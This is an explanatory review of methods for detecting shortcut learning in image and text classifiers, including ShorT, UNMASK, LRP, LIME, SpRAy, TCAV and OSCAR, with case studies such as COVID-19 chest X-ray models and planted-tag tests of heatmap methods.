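Deleting words from a text causes a similar problem. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes tests in which language models judged sentence pairs with all the nouns or all the verbs removed. A model that still does well on such text may be using a shortcut. But without the nouns, one model's most common answer rose from 38% to 65% of the MultiNLI pairs. Correcting for this shift reduced the measured loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9, so some of the apparent loss came from a change in the model's default answer.

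A low flip rate doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital, so a model that relied on the hospital could give the same answers after someone erased the tag.

### Features that are partly relevant

A patient's age is hard to edit out of an X-ray because it affects the bones, heart and lungs. Age is also a risk factor for many diseases, so a model may have good reason to use it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a method called ShorT for such cases. They count the use of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. This differs from the definition by relevance, under which a relevant feature can't be a shortcut.

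ShorT changes the model instead of the image:

1. Train many versions of the model with an extra output that predicts age. A setting controls whether training strengthens or suppresses age information inside the network.
2. Freeze each version and train a simple predictor to estimate age from its last internal layer. A small error means the layer contains a lot of age information.
3. Measure how strongly each version's diagnoses depend on age among patients with the same true condition.
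4. Check whether versions with more age information are less fair.

For the third step, the researchers fit one curve to patients who have the condition ($y=1$) and one to patients who do not ($y=0$):

$$\log\frac{P(\hat y=1\mid y,\text{age})}{P(\hat y=0\mid y,\text{age})}=\alpha_y+\beta_y\cdot\text{age},\qquad S=\frac{|\beta_1|+|\beta_0|}{2}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's diagnosis. A perfectly fair model has an $S$ of zero. An $S$ of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive diagnosis change by about 10% per decade of age for patients with the same true condition.

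Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a model to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They then repeated the experiment after removing some patients from the data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. In the table, a negative correlation means that versions with less age information tended to be fairer.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
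|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Link removed | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

The method gave the strongest signal where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and diagnosis in the training data, and no signal where they had removed it. The experiment also shows that finding age information inside a model is not enough to establish that the model relies on it. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, the odds of a positive diagnosis changed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained without the link, and by 47% in those trained with the strengthened link.

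ShorT can also suggest that unfairness has a cause other than a shortcut. A skin model was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggest others, such as acne looking different in older people. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the correlation between age information and fairness was −0.18, not far from the −0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

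The test requires recording the attribute and retraining the model many times. Its results describe the training procedure more than any one model in use. It shows whether age information contributes to unfairness, but not how much, and it does not explain any individual diagnosis. If a patient group is small, the fairness scores may also be too noisy to trust.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

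Some tests don't require the tester to suspect any particular feature. Any image can be split into frequency bands, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a test that removes the bands one at a time and ranks them by how much the model's performance suffers. The test then runs the model on images that contain only the top-ranked 5% of frequencies. If the model still does well, the test's developers consider a shortcut likely. But the core feature might also occupy a narrow band, as a hairline fracture could. Even if the model is using a shortcut, someone still has to work out what it is using in that band.

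Other detectors assume that models learn shortcuts before core features. Some evidence supports this. After one pass through the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' bird network classified most images correctly but misclassified nearly all of those in its worst group. If the assumption holds, the examples that a model gets wrong early in training are probably those in which the shortcut conflicts with the core features.

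The survey describes a detector by Nam and colleagues that makes this pattern stronger. They train an extra network with a penalty called generalised cross-entropy:

$$\ell_q(p)=\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual penalty, this one multiplies each example's influence on training by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, an example whose recorded label gets a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its influence, while one whose label gets 10% keeps 20%. The network therefore learns mainly from the easy examples, and the hard ones are the suspected conflicts. Another method, SPARE, groups examples by the network's outputs early in training, on the assumption that the smaller groups contain the conflicts.

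These detectors can mistake other hard examples for conflicting ones. Suppose that 5% of the labels in the tagged X-ray dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the images, and that the detector has learned only the tag. It will flag 95 images, about half of which are ordinary images with wrong labels. If the dataset had no tags, the detector might learn the visible signs of disease and flag the 150 patients whose signs are misleading. These patients may well deserve attention, but they would not be evidence of a shortcut.

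Detectors can also miss a shortcut that is present. *ShortKit-ML* reports that four of the twelve methods it tested on artificial data, including one based on generalised cross-entropy, did not detect even the strongest shortcut. These four methods need either information about how training proceeds or a model's predictions, and the artificial data included neither.

### UNMASK

A more informative search would name the shortcut and then check whether the model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate both steps for text in *UNMASK*. They showed GPT-4o small batches of MultiNLI examples without their labels and asked it for superficial patterns, such as the hypothesis containing "never" or "not". Each pattern came with a short program that tests whether a sentence pair has it. They then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive training, used these patterns.

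| Stage | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o proposes patterns | 625 |
| Remove near-identical descriptions | 395 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 |
| Merge similar patterns that match the same examples | 172 |
| Keep the top ten that predict a label | 10 |
| Screen the models on conflicting examples | 10 for BERT, 10 for RoBERTa |
| Edit the pattern out of the text | 9 for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa |

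To reach the top ten, a pattern had to raise the odds of some label by at least 50%, and do so again in held-out data.

The screening stage asks whether the model gives the linked label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. It compares this rate, $r_1$, with the rate in a control group without the pattern, $r_0$, using a two-proportion test:

$$z=\frac{r_1-r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

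The group sizes are $n_1$ and $n_0$, and $r$ is the rate in both groups combined. Suppose an X-ray model diagnoses disease in 10 of the 25 healthy patients with a tag and in 71 of the 475 healthy patients without one. The rates are 40% and 15%, and $z$ is about 3.3, well above the 2.33 needed to pass. But if staff tend to tag patients whose lungs look suspicious, the model could make the same errors without using the tag. The test can't distinguish a shortcut from a group of patients who are harder to diagnose. In UNMASK, it eliminated no patterns.

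The editing stage tested for reliance on a shortcut by having GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern while keeping the right answer the same. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the answer. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the probability of the label linked to it by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Rewriting sentence pairs to share fewer words lowered the probability of "entailment" (the label for a hypothesis that follows from the premise) by up to 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three of the nine patterns confirmed for BERT are versions of word overlap, so the nine are not all separate shortcuts.

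Neither model showed significant reliance on the pattern of "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern had the strongest link to a label of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. They are right in general, but this pattern is poor evidence. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did, and the result was not significant because there were only 27 edited pairs. Another pattern, with 78 pairs, gives more convincing evidence, because RoBERTa showed almost no response to edits that clearly affected BERT.

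The edits themselves may explain some of the measured effect. A human reviewer checked 50 language-inference edits and found that five might have changed the right answer, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten did so, even a perfect model could show an average fall of up to 10 points. Two results suggest that the edits do not explain all of the effect. RoBERTa received the same edits as BERT and did not respond to some of them. In a control experiment on film reviews, the edits changed the predicted probabilities by less than one point on average.

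Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to models that detect toxic online comments. They found that mentions of religious and ethnic groups made the models more likely to call a comment toxic, which is a clear shortcut. Words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. UNMASK listed these words as a shortcut too, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which of the features a model uses are irrelevant to its task.

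## How are explanations of a model used to find shortcuts?

Behavioural tests work best when the tester already suspects a particular feature. Explanations can help testers find features to suspect, because they show which parts of an input, or which concepts, contributed to a model's answer. A person still has to decide whether these belong to the task, and every method requires some human choices before it produces an explanation.

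### Input gradients

One of the oldest feature attributions measures how much a model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. For pixel $x_j$ and score $f(x)$, it is the size of the gradient:

$$G_j(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

In the linear model described earlier, which adds up the products $w_jx_j$, the size of the gradient is $|w_j|$ for every X-ray. A gradient map would therefore highlight the corner where a hospital tag might appear even if the X-ray has no tag, whereas a map of $w_jx_j$ would leave that corner blank. But because the gradient map is the same for every X-ray, it can't show whether a tag contributed to a particular diagnosis. In a nonlinear model, the gradient can also be close to zero when the tag has made the model so certain that slightly changing the pixels barely affects its output.

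Averaging gradients over many examples can reveal a shortcut that always appears in the same place. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, studied networks that classify sequences of measurements, such as heart recordings. They added a spike to the first measurement of every training example in one class. On one dataset, this cut accuracy on normal test data from 90% to 49%. To detect the spike, they average the gradient of the training penalty $\ell$ over the $n_c$ examples of class $c$ at each time $t$, then compute how much of the total falls on a single point:

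$$\delta_{t,c}=\left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{it}}\right|,\qquad \text{score}(c)=\frac{\max_t\delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t\delta_{t,c}}$$

Averaging cancels out gradients that point in different directions, so a spike that matters in the same way every time stands out. With a threshold of 0.15, the method flagged the right class in 19 of 24 datasets with a spike and flagged nothing in the 24 clean versions. These results are promising, but they overstate the method's reliability. The highest clean score was 0.146, so a slightly lower threshold would have produced a false alarm, and the researchers used only datasets in which the spike had clearly harmed the network. The method would probably have much more difficulty detecting a shortcut whose position varied.

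### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the score itself instead of measuring its sensitivity to change. It starts with the model's output and works backwards through the network, and each neuron passes its share of the score to the neurons that fed it. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, it receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

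Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 received a contribution of 2 from one neuron and 1 from another. The first contributor gets a relevance of 0.6 and the second gets 0.3. At the end, every pixel has a relevance, and these add up to the model's score. Practitioners choose among several versions of the rule for different kinds of layer, so the heatmap partly depends on their choices.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared LRP with gradients on a network that played the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball itself, while the gradients were strongest around it, where moving the ball would have changed the network's prediction most. As the network learned to win by digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks, LRP assigned more relevance to the tunnel, but the gradients did not respond to it.

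They also used LRP to compare a neural network with an older type of image classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. In the published example, the network's heatmap highlights the horse and rider, while the older model's highlights a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Without the tag, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

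The researchers say the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, although anyone looking at the photographs could have seen them. The heatmap highlighted the corner, a person recognised the tag there and knew that it had nothing to do with horses, and the edits confirmed that the model depended on it.

Heatmaps can also roughly measure how much a model relies on an object's surroundings. Lapuschkin and colleagues took boxes that people had drawn around objects and divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. The older model had a high ratio for boats because it mostly detected water. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the network still used the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat.

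### LIME and the huskies

Gradients and LRP require access to the inside of a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only inputs and outputs. To explain the classification of one image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the model on all of them.
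3. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the original model's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original image.
4. Show the patches with the largest weights.

For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. If $z'$ records which parts are present in the altered copy $z$, the simple model $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

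where $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original input $x$. The user sets a limit on how many parts $g$ may use, so that the explanation stays readable.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was 94% accurate on a held-out test. For one message, LIME showed that the classifier's decision depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

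"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

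| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the experiment made the shortcut easy to find. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and the two errors already suggested that the snow mattered, which 12 students noticed without the explanations. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same questions again may have made some students more suspicious.

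LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts someone has chosen, such as patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no selection of patches can explain the decision. The overall brightness or blur that a scanner gives its X-rays would cause the same difficulty.

### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

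Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow and can miss a rarely used shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups a dataset's heatmaps by similarity. A person can then inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images.

1. **Compute the heatmaps.** The analyst chooses a class, such as "horse", and uses LRP to make a heatmap for each of its images.
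2. **Shrink them.** The analyst reduces all the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them comparable and speeds up the calculations.
3. **Cluster them.** The program measures how similar the heatmaps are to one another and uses spectral clustering to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. **Choose the clusters to examine.** The analyst looks for a gap in a list of numbers that the clustering produces.
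5. **Inspect the clusters.** A person looks at the heatmaps and images in each group and works out what the model is using.

The list in the fourth step consists of the eigenvalues of a matrix. In its simplest form, this matrix is $L=D-A$, where $A$ holds the similarity of every pair of heatmaps and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of $A$. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that the original researchers identified this structure by eye. It extends SpRAy by turning the clustering output into a two-dimensional map of the images, which a person also inspects.

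SpRAy grouped the older model's heatmaps for horse photographs into four clusters. One showed horses with riders, one showed hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, and two showed copyright tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. People then supplied descriptions such as "horse and rider", recognised that two clusters showed the same shortcut, and judged that hurdles are not part of a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore overstate what the clustering does when they write that SpRAy summarises a model's strategies without any human interaction.

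SpRAy also found a shortcut that these researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded oblong photographs by repeating the edge pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually added plain blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. This shortcut is better evidence that SpRAy is useful than the horse tags, which the researchers had already found from individual heatmaps.

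In a simpler example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained a model on handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy divided the zeros into two clusters, one that the model recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape. This pattern suits SpRAy because the contrast between the clusters makes the shortcut noticeable. If every zero had been red, SpRAy might have found only one cluster, with nothing to mark it as unusual.

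### Testing for a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for testing whether a model uses a particular property, or concept, such as stripes or blur, wherever it occurs. The user collects images that show the concept and random images that do not, runs both through the network, and records the activations, or internal values, at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, $v_C$, points from the activations of the random images towards those of the concept images.

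The next step is to measure whether moving an image's activations in this direction would raise the score of a class. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$ and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images in the class for which this sensitivity is positive:

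$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{\text{number of images in class }k\text{ with }S_{C,k}(x)>0}{\text{number of images in class }k}$$

To test for the hospital tag, a user would collect tagged and untagged X-rays and calculate the vector for "tag". If moving in that direction raised the disease score for 450 of 500 diseased patients, the TCAV score would be 0.9. A meaningless direction can also score high by chance, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation with many sets of random images and test whether the scores consistently differ from 0.5.

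They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in networks trained to recognise objects, although nobody had trained these networks to recognise gender. The wearer's gender doesn't determine whether something is an apron, so this looks like a shortcut. However, the score measures only how often a concept pushes the network towards the class, not how strongly, so a concept could have a score of 1 and barely affect any answer.

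Before the calculation, the user has to judge which concept to test and which examples to use. If all the tagged X-rays came from one hospital, the vector for "tag" might represent that hospital's scanner instead. The user also will not get a score for tags without thinking to test for them.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way, tested them on data from other sources, and used explanations to find out why they failed. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

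The researchers assembled two datasets. Dataset I followed common practice at the time. Its COVID-positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, would therefore predict the diagnosis. Dataset II was meant to improve on this by taking all its images from the Valencia region of Spain, but the 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital, while the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

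DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. The figures come from their charts.

| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about 47% of their performance above 0.5, the score for guessing, in the first case and 60% in the second. Simpler models failed in the same way. The researchers also considered whether the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently, since the published X-rays probably showed unusually clear signs of it while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. Counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of the disease did not eliminate the drop in performance.

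The drop showed that something was wrong but not what the networks were using. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps by a method called Expected Gradients. For pixel $i$ of image $x$ it calculates

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a COVID-negative training image and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, so the method gradually blends the negative image into $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way. This helps when the gradient disappears because the network is certain. A person also has to choose the comparison images, although the heatmaps looked similar when the researchers used images from the other dataset.

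Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19, and the researchers had to know that to recognize the shortcuts. They also had to work out why the edges might matter, and concluded that the edges probably reflected how patients were positioned and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back. In Dataset II, 58% of the images from the positive source were front-to-back views, compared with 5% of those from the negative source.

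The next step was to produce counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray might look if it belonged to the opposite class. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network, $G$, to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and another, $F$, to do the reverse. Further networks tried to tell the results from real X-rays, which forced $G$ and $F$ to make them convincing. An additional penalty,

$$\|F(G(x))-x\|_1,$$

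kept them from changing more than necessary, because converting an image to the opposite class and back had to restore the original. Comparing the images before and after conversion, the researchers saw that $G$ and $F$ changed the density of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease. They also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

These images reveal differences between the two groups of X-rays, but a COVID-19 classifier does not necessarily use them. The researchers therefore ran the converted images through their classifiers. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that the images typically fooled the classifiers. The changes must have included features that the classifiers relied on, but they occurred all at once, so this test could not show how much each one mattered.

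To separate them, the researchers edited individual features by hand. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. If $r$ of the $n$ random edits had a larger effect, the p-value was $(r+1)/(n+1)$. The probabilities below are converted from the study's log odds.

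| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved in a negative image | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

A single marker raised one patient's predicted probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. But none of the three edits moved the probability across 50%, so the flip rate would have been zero. These results describe individual images, but together with the heatmaps and the converted images, they are strong evidence that the networks used markers and positioning.

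The study shows both reasons for removing a shortcut, reliability and interpretability, in the same models. The networks lost much of their performance on data from other hospitals, and a doctor would not have guessed that a confident, correct diagnosis depended partly on the style of a letter "L" or "R".

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even tests on outside data can fail to reveal shortcuts. Networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray on the other dataset, and the difference in positioning appeared in both datasets. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore have come from shortcuts. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is a reasonable inference from the loss of about half, but no experiment measured the share directly.

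Their methods were also better suited to markers and borders than to subtle properties of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 X-ray collection assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

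### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a model that has already learned, often without labels, to represent images as lists of numbers, and add a small classifier for their own task. The original model makes no diagnosis to explain, but its lists can be used to calculate how similar two images are, usually by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An extension of LRP divides this similarity among pairs of pixels, one from each image, so that a person can see which parts of the two images the model represents as similar.

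*Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) used explanations to find shortcuts in several models. A medical image model represented some COVID-19 X-rays as similar because they had written annotations. Another model, which looks for defects in manufactured products by measuring how much an image differs from normal ones, was sensitive to fine-grained noise. It missed more defects after a change to the software that resized the images.

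A shortcut of this kind can spread to every classifier that developers build on the same model, even if their own data is clean. It is also harder to judge, because whether an annotation is irrelevant depends on the task, and the original model has no single task.

### Heatmaps as a statistical test

Some shortcuts cover features that people can't see even when a heatmap highlights them. Networks can determine a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan, for example, but the highlighted areas may look unremarkable to a doctor. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a test for such cases called OSCAR. It checks whether a model that diagnoses disease concentrates on the same areas as a model that detects sex. The procedure has six steps:

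1. **Prepare three models.** The first is the diagnostic model under investigation. The second makes the same diagnosis but learns from data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women. The third learns to predict sex.
2. **Make heatmaps** for each model on every test image.
3. **Rank the regions.** Divide all the images into the same regions, average the heatmap within each one, and rank the regions by importance.
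4. **Combine the ranks.** For each model, take the median rank of every region across the test images.
5. **Compare the models** by correlating their ranks, and test whether the result could be due to chance.
6. **Map the regions** that contribute most to the correlation.

A plain correlation between the diagnostic model and the sex model would be misleading, because both might concentrate on the middle of the image for good reasons. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the ranks of the balanced model can account for. If $r_{ds}$ is the correlation between the diagnostic model and the sex model, and $r_{db}$ and $r_{sb}$ are their correlations with the balanced model, the partial correlation is

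$$\rho=\frac{r_{ds}-r_{db}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{db}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

Suppose the diagnostic and sex models each have a correlation of 0.9 with the balanced model and 0.81 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for the balanced model, is zero because their resemblance to the balanced model fully explains their resemblance to each other. If they instead had correlations of 0.5 with the balanced model and 0.8 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.73, which would suggest a shortcut.

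Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on data in which they had made sex a strong predictor of the label. In the portraits and chest X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images did not fit this pattern. They used two neural networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

| Images and task | Partial correlation, ResNet50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits: blond or not | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays: fluid around the lungs | 0.91 | 0.79 |
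| Brain scans: Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 | Not tested |

The partial correlation fell as the researchers added conflicting examples to the training data, while worst-group accuracy rose. For chest X-rays the correlation moved towards zero, and for portraits it became negative. This is stronger evidence that the test can tell a shortcut from its absence than high values alone would be. The amount of information about sex inside the networks hardly changed, however. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal values of the portrait networks with an AUC of 0.982 for the biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one. This supports Brown and colleagues' finding, in their work on patients' age, that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it.

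OSCAR calculates a p-value by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often chance produces a correlation at least as strong. This probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because shuffling treats the regions as independent when neighbouring regions of a heatmap tend to have similar values. The standard heatmap for ResNet50 starts as a 7 by 7 grid, which the researchers enlarged and then divided into as many as 784 regions, so most of those regions are not separate pieces of evidence. The steady fall in the correlation as the shortcut weakened is more persuasive than any single p-value.

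OSCAR replaces the inspection of individual heatmaps with a number, but it still depends on human judgement. Someone has to suspect that the network is using sex as a shortcut, record sex for the training images, and build a reasonably balanced dataset. Someone also has to choose regions that cover the same part of the face or body in every image. Interpreting the final map takes judgement too. For portraits, it highlighted the lower part of the face, which fits the idea that the network was using gender to predict hair colour. For chest X-rays, the pattern was spread out. The researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue may explain it, but they warn that what the network does may not match an explanation that makes sense to people.

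As a further check, Achara and colleagues weakened the influence of the regions linked to the shortcut and strengthened that of the regions linked to the task, without retraining the network. For ResNet50 on portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to random places, worst-group accuracy stayed at about 21% on average, so the map had located something the network used. They chose the strength of the adjustment using labelled images from the balanced test set, which a developer might not have. For chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with InceptionV3, perhaps because fluid can collect in different places and no fixed map can separate it from the signs of a patient's sex.

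## Do explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected?

Explanations have exposed some shortcuts that surprised researchers, such as the padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found around aeroplane photographs. These successes don't show how often explanations fail, because shortcuts that everyone missed go unreported. To measure the failures, researchers have to plant a shortcut and check whether an explanation would have revealed it.

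Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of whether explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They considered an engineer who receives a finished model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They concluded that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the engineer already suspects, but can't reliably reveal one she doesn't suspect.

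### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development (the "bone age") from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they put a tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

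They then checked that the model relied on the signal. For a signal $c$ planted in class $j$, they define the spurious score as

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\big(f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal and $x+c$ is the same image with the signal added. This is a flip rate that counts only changes to class $j$. If a model puts 100 untagged X-rays in other classes, and adding a tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The experiment therefore covers only very strong shortcuts. Partial reliance on a tag would presumably be harder to detect.

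### Known signals, missed signals and false alarms

The researchers tested four feature attributions: the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Integrated Gradients resembles the Expected Gradients method described earlier but starts from a blank image. Guided Backpropagation passes only positive values back through the network. The researchers compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

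They defined three main measures:

- **Known signal:** how closely a shortcut model's heatmap of a tagged image matches an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely a shortcut model's heatmap of an untagged image matches a normal model's heatmap of that image. A high score is bad, because nothing would look unusual to the engineer.
- **False alarm:** how closely a normal model's heatmap of a tagged image matches a shortcut model's. A high score is bad, because the engineer might reject a sound model. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

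The results for bone age with a planted tag were as follows.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but also seemed to mark it when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps of normal models were closer to the ideal tag heatmap (0.76) than those of shortcut models (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the tester also removes the tag and sees the answer change.

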